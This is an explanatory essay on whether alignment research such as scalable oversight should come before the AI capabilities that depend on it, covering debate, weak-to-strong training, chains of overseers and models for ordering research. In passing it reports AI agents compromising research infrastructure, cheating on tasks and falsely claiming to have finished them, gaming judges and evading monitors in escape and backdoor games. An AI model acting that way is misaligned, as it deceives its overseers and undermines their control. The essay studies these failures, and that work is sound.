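# Should alignment research that may fail come before the AI capabilities that depend on it?

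## What does it mean for an AI capability to depend on unsolved alignment research?

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. It is needed because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, as a programmer writes accounting software. They run an automated training process that adjusts the numerical settings of a very large network until the network does well on its training tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that, as a result, there is no line of code to debug when something goes wrong.

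Alignment remains an unsolved problem. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes it as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

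Developers are planning AI capabilities that people could use safely only if some unsolved alignment research succeeds. A *prerequisite* is a research result that people need before they can use a given capability safely, and a *dependent capability* is one that requires such a result. Whether to work on the prerequisite first depends largely on its *tractability*, meaning how much progress effort can produce on the problem, including whether any amount of effort would solve it. A team that has worked on a problem for five years without success often cannot tell whether it needs another year or whether no solution exists.

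### The case of AI systems that do research

The plan to have AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do AI research illustrates the difficulty well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that they finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

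Anthropic, a rival developer, is on the same path with its model Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. By August Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person does not have to understand the work, and Bodkin and colleagues think that approval without understanding is meaningless.

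Human checking can fall behind because there is too much to check. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Checking can also fail because the work is too hard to judge, however much time the reviewer has. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

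The two problems call for different remedies. A company can deal with volume by slowing down, hiring reviewers or inspecting samples. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without AI help. If the staff cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. This is a *gate*, a point that a project may pass only if it has achieved a stated result. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading laboratory, but they need no scientific breakthrough.

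When an AI's work is too hard for people to judge, they need a method for overseeing it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people, or weaker systems that people trust, judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as how to make good use of limited human attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. These methods have made progress in limited settings, but whether they would work for much stronger systems is an open question. The automated researcher therefore depends on an oversight method good enough to judge its results.

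Some kinds of research need that prerequisite more than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Capabilities research is comparatively crisp, because developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system would do harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance to find out. They rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

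They also have to combine the results into an overall safety assessment. Ten reassuring experiments are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker evidence if they all rest on one mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues treat combining the results as a hard task in its own right, because the overall assessment could be badly wrong even if every individual result is correct.

Agents already do useful work, however, on the parts of alignment research that are well defined. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that retrain models to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception, flattery of the user or compliance with harmful requests. Public benchmarks exist for many of these faults, so the researchers could measure success. The same paper treats scalable oversight separately, as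 a problem that is hard to supervise. Success in reducing measurable faults is therefore weak evidence that agents could also develop the missing method of oversight.

### Technical dependence and safety dependence

In a *technical dependence*, the product does not work until the prerequisite is met. Early AI assistants are a fair example. A model that has learned only to predict text will often continue a question instead of answering it. Developers changed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Pachocki counts the technique as alignment progress and calls it key to training those assistants. If it had failed and nothing had replaced it, the developers would have noticed in their first tests and had a much poorer product to sell.

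A capability has a *safety dependence* on alignment research when a company can sell a working product but nobody can vouch for its safety. Current agents are in this position. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A model with either fault can still be useful for ordinary programming.

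Pachocki divides the field along roughly the same line. *Goal alignment* concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and Pachocki calls this work extremely relevant in practice. *Value alignment* concerns whether it holds to general principles when instructions conflict or when a situation is unlike anything in its training. A customer notices poor goal alignment within minutes, but poor value alignment may stay hidden until an unusual situation arises, perhaps one in which the system has reason to think nobody is watching. Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, and working out what a person wants does take some grasp of that person's values.

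The automated researcher has both kinds of dependence. If it writes code that crashes, or proposes a training method that lowers benchmark scores, its developers find out and the project stalls. But if it produces a mistaken argument that the next model is safe, the argument may look as good as a correct one. The same system could therefore be excellent for capabilities research and untrustworthy for alignment research.

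This difference determines what happens if the research fails. If the dependence is technical, nobody has to enforce the order of work, because there is nothing to release without the prerequisite. If the dependence is one of safety, the system works anyway, and somebody has to decide to give it up. In July 2026, OpenAI made such a decision after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The training still worked technically, but the company judged the safeguards too weak.

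When a model doesn't meet a safety requirement, much of the effort going into it can move to other models. In August OpenAI restricted work on its strongest class of models, Astra, to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the decline. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers switching models, though one week at one company is thin evidence.

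A developer may also carry on because it does not know that the research has failed. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a programme whose staff know they have found no solution from one whose staff believe they have succeeded because they have not detected their errors. In the first case, the developer still has to choose whether to carry on, under commercial pressure. In the second, it carries on because it sincerely believes it has met its own condition for proceeding.

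They give several reasons why handing the research to AI makes undetected errors more likely. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain after training tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is less informative. The tests on impossible coding tasks raise a further concern. If some alignment problem has no solution, an agent assigned to it faces the same situation, quite possibly without the automatic checks that exposed the false reports in those tests.

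A safety dependence arguably leaves a company less free than this suggests. Customers drop products that embarrass them, regulators can step in, and accidents force changes, as OpenAI's pause shows. These pressures probably help a good deal with faults that come to light in small and recoverable ways, but they are a poor safeguard against faults that first appear in a system able to do catastrophic damage. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most sciences survive bad judgement because later work exposes the error. In alignment, the error could be exposed by the deployment of a dangerous system.

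### Four policies, and what each assumes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it can proceed without the present risks. Existing safe applications would stay available. The proposal is based on the view that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that success is far from guaranteed. This is mainly a claim about how fast alignment research is progressing relative to capabilities, so a person could accept it and still think alignment can eventually be solved. If alignment turns out to be insoluble, the halt could continue indefinitely.

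*Front-loading* means putting most of the effort into the uncertain research before most of the spending on the capability that depends on it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, comes closest to this position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated international slowdown, to prevent existentially dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Lifland assumes that alignment will be solved, but only over many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the plan needs an international agreement. If China refused one, Lifland would want development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

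**Parallel development** means working on the prerequisite and the dependent capability at the same time. Its clearest advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up. Amodei assumes that work on the problem can make progress within years, and expects that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

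Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this outlook the "operational excellence theory of alignment", on which AI turns out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than argues for it. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the time needed, doubting that a year or two would be enough even with AI speeding up the safety research. But they are partly talking about different targets, since a large reduction in risk could come well before anyone knows with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Part of the dispute is over how much risk a developer may accept while the research is unfinished.

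**Build first and use the stronger models to solve alignment.** Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual form of this plan. Developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. The agents then help gather evidence that the next, slightly stronger generation is safe, and take over the main responsibility for research once they outperform people at it. OpenAI comes closest to this approach today, since it is building an automated researcher partly in the hope that it will help solve alignment. The company combines this with parallel development, saying that it is working to scale safety measures alongside capabilities. It admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

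In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a related approach, which is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of people now alive, waiting is most worthwhile when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, the wait can be short. If there is no progress, launching at once is best in the model unless the initial risk is extreme.

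Building the capabilities first means assuming that people are unlikely to solve alignment soon on their own, and that AI systems can solve it before they become too dangerous to use. Pachocki holds something like the first assumption. He doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how trained systems behave in new situations without help from more powerful AI. The second assumption is circular, because developers would use AI systems to find a method of oversight but would need such a method to know whether the systems had found one. Supporters can reply that each step is small, so people and trusted AI systems need only judge work slightly beyond their own. That works only if the first generation is trustworthy and errors don't build up from one generation to the next. Anthropic, whose models already write most of its code, says that one of the things it is least certain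 about is how, or whether, alignment gets solved once AI systems build their successors.

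## What is known about whether scalable oversight can work?

Experiments on scalable oversight have produced uneven gains, mostly on tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers. No one has proved that any method will work on much stronger systems, or that every method must fail. Most of the research is on having AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and having each generation of models oversee the next.

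### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. One model gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. A developer can use the verdict as the reward in training. The method relies on the assumption that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

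The judge does not have to understand the whole problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one model that writes a large piece of software and another that reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer challenges a single step, and the argument narrows until they disagree only about which version of a software library the program uses. A person can check that quickly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives the idea some mathematical support by showing that, in a formal model, a judge can reach the correct verdict after inspecting only a small part of the debate.

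In the best-known early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive model arguing alone made them less accurate.

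Those judges could not read the story, however, so accurate quotations were bound to help them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They compared debate with a model defending its answer unopposed, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

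In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate, though they warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening objection, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

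Debate also helps people who start with mistaken beliefs, though not by much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. In the main design, a participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single adviser produced no improvement. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%.

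The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This is a problem for any plan to have AI systems take over the judging when people cannot keep up.

It is also uncertain whether arguing for the truth remains an advantage as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims, but AI persuaders did not. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite trend, but their judges could rely on verified quotations. The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers who worked through their disagreement together helped the weakest judges more than debaters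 did, by 6.3% on average, but were slightly less useful to stronger judges.

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge reach a verdict. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts faces a harder problem, because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker model that could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself.

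Without a critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised its peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

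The critic could cheat too. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the trained critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

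There is a deeper theoretical difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a claim into many smaller ones, so that a flaw exists somewhere but neither side can find it. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong and still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this:

1. The *prover* breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
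3. The prover picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate repeats on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that any estimate is wrong, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using a comparable amount of computation.

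This protection also makes the method reject some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent steps to be true. If each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but at 98% per step the figure falls to 13%. The method is designed to reject arguments like this one, where a tiny difference in the estimates changes the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important alignment questions have arguments that are less sensitive to such differences. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

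### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgement. Weak-to-strong training accepts poor supervision and relies on the strong model to learn the right lesson from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

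gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best possible version of the student 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its teacher because a large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so the labels might only need to indicate which task people want done.

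GPT-4, when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to make confident predictions. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to real alignment training. The experiment may also overstate how well the method would work on a superhuman model. GPT-4 had learned from text written by capable people, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge might appear in no human text. Such a model might also be very good at imitating human errors.

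In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' success only partly carried over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. The original experiments used two small open models. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they saw no statistically significant gain. They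 tried only one idea, and they suspect that their simple scoring method partly explains the result.

Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Because the researchers understood the task, they were able to catch and disqualify these entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations rather than having ideas.

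### Chains of overseers

Supporters of building the capabilities first hope to repeat oversight in small steps, with each generation of models checking the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would succeed. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

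p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then measured how quickly each role improves as models' general ability increases. In debate, judges became more accurate as their ability increased, but debaters did not become harder to judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did.

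Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often the best chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first guard.

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI escaping | 9.4% |

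Debate appears to work best, but a judge would succeed half the time by guessing. Success rates fall further as the final system gets stronger.

Adding steps to a chain makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. A chain of seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds less than half the time. In the model, extra steps help when guards gain more from general ability than their opponents do. When the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, one step is usually best. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, which may not be true in practice. It also relies on AI models that researchers told to misbehave, and a system with harmful aims of its own might behave differently.

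### Arguments that the problem is unsolvable

Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that no amount of effort will be enough. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) is an influential example. The main tool in this literature is Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack, such as never producing a harmful output. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

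The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. For any program P, someone could write a new program that silently runs P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so a perfect alignment checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

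The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs. It does not prevent a developer from checking one particular program, or a family of programs written to be easy to check. For instance, a program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful systems, notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so checking whether a machine is moral or contained may be possible.

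In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so it always stops, and in principle a developer could test every input. This is infeasible in practice because even a 300-bit input, less than 40 characters of text, has about 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

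Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default. But the filter guarantees only that outputs are good by its own test. Someone still has to write a test that recognises harmful outputs from a system more capable than its makers, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a stronger version of the impossibility argument, while conceding that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. A general AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI cannot solve this, because any supervisor able to audit a general system is itself a general system that needs auditing. If that is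 right, no chain of overseers can guarantee safety unconditionally.

A developer could respond by permitting only the rewrites it can verify, even if that means refusing some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a real sacrifice of generality or exactness, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how much capability people would have to give up. Most research on scalable oversight also aims for a low error rate rather than proof. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any limited checking scheme that accepts valid evidence, there is some sequence of changes it would fail to catch. This does not establish how likely a real system is to follow such a sequence, although a system trying to evade checks might look for one.

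### How hard do experts think the problem is?

The proofs do not settle the matter, so experts rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Turing and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton considered loss of control over superintelligence the default outcome, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, put the chance close to zero and Amodei put it at 10 to 20%. These estimates combine views about how difficult the problem is with guesses about how hard people will try to solve it.

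The *alignment difficulty scale* has ten levels, defined by which technique would be enough to align AI systems. At level one, the systems turn out well more or less by default. At levels two and three, feedback from people, or from AI systems imitating human feedback, is enough. Scalable oversight is enough at level four, but at level five it needs help from AI research assistants. By levels six and seven, developers also need to inspect a model's internal workings or run risky experiments on it. At levels eight and nine, alignment requires new theory or a replacement for today's neural networks, and at level ten it is impossible. Even if scalable oversight works, it is therefore unnecessary below level four and not enough on its own above it.

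*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in 2023, uses a simpler division into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario is true, and warned that the pessimistic one could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

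Taylor and colleagues found in December 2026 that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This gives some reason for concern, but a trend in current systems cannot show which level of the scale is correct. A developer could assign a probability to each level and plan its work accordingly, but experts have not agreed on the probabilities.

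### What result would show that the research had failed?

Several findings would count against a particular method. In weak-to-strong training, the share of the performance gap recovered might shrink steadily as students get stronger. Critics might stop being better than judges at spotting mistakes, or a judge's accuracy might collapse during training even with a critic's help. In games like those of Engels and colleagues, systems evading oversight might keep improving faster than the systems guarding against them.

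Researchers can check whether oversight works only on tasks where they know the right answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, and they withheld the answers from the debate training to imitate a task without them. The tasks that most need oversight, such as judging open-ended research, have no known answers, and results on a substitute task can overstate or understate how well oversight would work on them.

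A method's failure is also weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried. The human researchers in the weak-to-strong study got a poor result, but the agents did better within days, which showed that the problem was not intractable. However, the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave reason to doubt that the agents had solved it.

Oversight research also has no agreed standard for success. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. If oversight had a similar limit, a developer would struggle to show that its system met it, because measuring a rate that low takes a great many realistic trials. A system that recognised the trials could also behave well in all of them.

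A developer can still choose the tasks, the required score and a deadline before the research begins. Failing to reach that score by the deadline would give it a clear reason to hold back the capability that depends on the research, even if the problem might be solvable.

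## In what order should tasks be tried when one may be impossible?

To set a sensible deadline for a piece of research, a developer needs a rough estimate of the effort it will take. For scalable oversight, nobody can estimate this even to within a factor of ten. The developer also has to decide what else to work on while the answer is unknown. Both decisions have fairly simple mathematical models, which are most useful for showing which beliefs each decision depends on.

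### How likely is further effort to succeed?

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a model for one-off problems of unknown difficulty. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in money or working time. People solve the problem once they have spent D on it, and they get nothing before then.

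Nobody knows D in advance. When people are unsure even of its order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 researcher-years as between 100 and 200. If x is the least effort that might be enough and y is the most, then

chance of success by the time total effort reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 640 to 1,280, though the second step costs 64 times as much.

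The formula assumes that a solution exists. To allow for an impossible problem, a team can set aside some probability that no effort will be enough. Suppose a team has already spent 10 researcher-years on an oversight problem without solving it. It sees a 30% chance that the problem is impossible and spreads the other 70% over the next seven doublings, at 10% each. After n failed doublings, it has ruled out n of those possibilities, so

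chance that the next doubling succeeds = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.1n)

chance that the problem is impossible = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.1n)

| Failed doublings | Researcher-years spent | Next doubling succeeds | Problem is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 80 | 14% | 43% |
| 5 | 320 | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | 640 | 25% | 75% |

Both chances rise because three failures eliminate the easiest versions of the problem, and the remaining possibilities share the probability that those versions had. The next doubling is therefore more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start, but the project's overall chance of success has dropped from 70% to 57%. Each doubling also takes twice as much work as the one before. Each of the first 10 researcher-years adds one percentage point to the chance of success, but after three failures, each of the next 80 adds less than a fifth of a point.

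The growing chance of success per doubling depends on the assumption that any solvable problem will be solved by 1,280 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, a solvable problem has the same chance of being solved at each doubling. If that chance is 20%, and the problem has a 30% chance of being impossible, the chance that the next doubling succeeds falls from 14% at the start to 11% after three failures. A team that knows only that it has failed three times can't tell which distribution is right. Under both, each failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible.

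In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt measures tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the chance of eventual success, y is the upper limit on the effort needed, and z is the effort so far. Raising y from 100 times z to 10,000 times z only halves this number, while lowering p from 50% to 5% divides it by ten. Doubts about whether alignment can be solved at all should therefore affect a developer's plans more than doubts about how long it would take.

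The follow-up also compares paying for research now with investing the money for a year and doing the research then. It assumes 3% interest and at least an even chance of a solution before people have done a thousand times as much research as they have today. Under those assumptions, it is better to do the research now until total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. For a problem whose solution would be worth billions of dollars a year, this is a good argument against waiting. But the calculation treats the cost of research as constant, and a developer who expects AI to make alignment research much cheaper next year has an additional reason to wait.

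Cotton-Barratt warns against judging the whole problem by its easier parts, because one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty. The calculations also hold only if a team recognises success when it happens. If the team could find a solution without realising it, a lack of visible success is weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

### A bad approach or a hard problem?

When an approach to a problem fails, researchers cannot easily tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this situation. A researcher can spend resources to think up new approaches and then divides working time among them. Some approaches are flawed and never work. A valid one can produce a breakthrough at any moment, and is more likely to do so on a given day if the problem is easy.

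If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort, then drop it and never return. If the researcher doesn't know, the best policy includes returning to dropped approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs come half as fast if it is hard. The researcher spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach, then the same on the second, without a breakthrough. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first approach is valid falls from 75% to 41% during the first stretch, then rises to 43% during the second. It rises because the second approach's failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would explain why a valid first approach had not worked yet. The researcher then works on both for a while before thinking up a third.

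For oversight, this means that one method's failure can weaken the case for giving up on another. If debate gave disappointing results and weak-to-strong training then did too, the second result would be a mild reason to try debate for longer.

Wu also considers the case in which a hard problem is impossible, where the researcher tries only a limited number of new approaches. If hard problems are slow to solve but possible, the researcher never stops looking for new approaches. After long enough without success, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed, and their failure is not evidence about how hard the problem is. The researcher's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards its starting point, where a new approach was worth trying.

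It therefore matters quite a lot whether a proof or strong argument that alignment is impossible could be found, because the implications of a long run of failures depend on this. Wu's model gives no rule for when to abandon the project, because it assumes that continued work on old approaches takes only the researcher's time. A developer paying for staff and computing power would need to stop at some point.

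### The rule for ordering tasks

Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed, and the developer abandons it if either fails. Task A costs a and succeeds with probability p. Task B costs b and succeeds with probability q. The developer pays for the second task only if the first succeeds, so the expected costs are

A first: a + p × b

B first: b + q × a

Starting with A is cheaper when a + pb is less than b + qa. Rearranging gives

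a ÷ (1 − p) < b ÷ (1 − q)

The project's chance of success is p × q in either order, where p and q are the two tasks' chances of success, so the developer should choose the order with the lower expected cost. That means starting with the task that has the lower ratio of cost to probability of failure.

The same rule works for any number of tasks. If a task has a higher ratio than the one right after it, the two-task result shows that swapping them lowers the expected cost of the pair. The swap doesn't affect earlier tasks, or later ones, because the developer reaches the later ones only if both tasks in the pair succeed, whichever comes first. Each swap therefore lowers the total expected cost, and swapping until no such pair remains puts all the tasks in order from lowest ratio to highest.

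Mitten published the rule in 1960. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) notes that Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) reached it independently in other settings. The rule applies both to a machine that runs only if every part works and to a product that a company can launch only if it passes every safety test.

### Oversight first or capability first?

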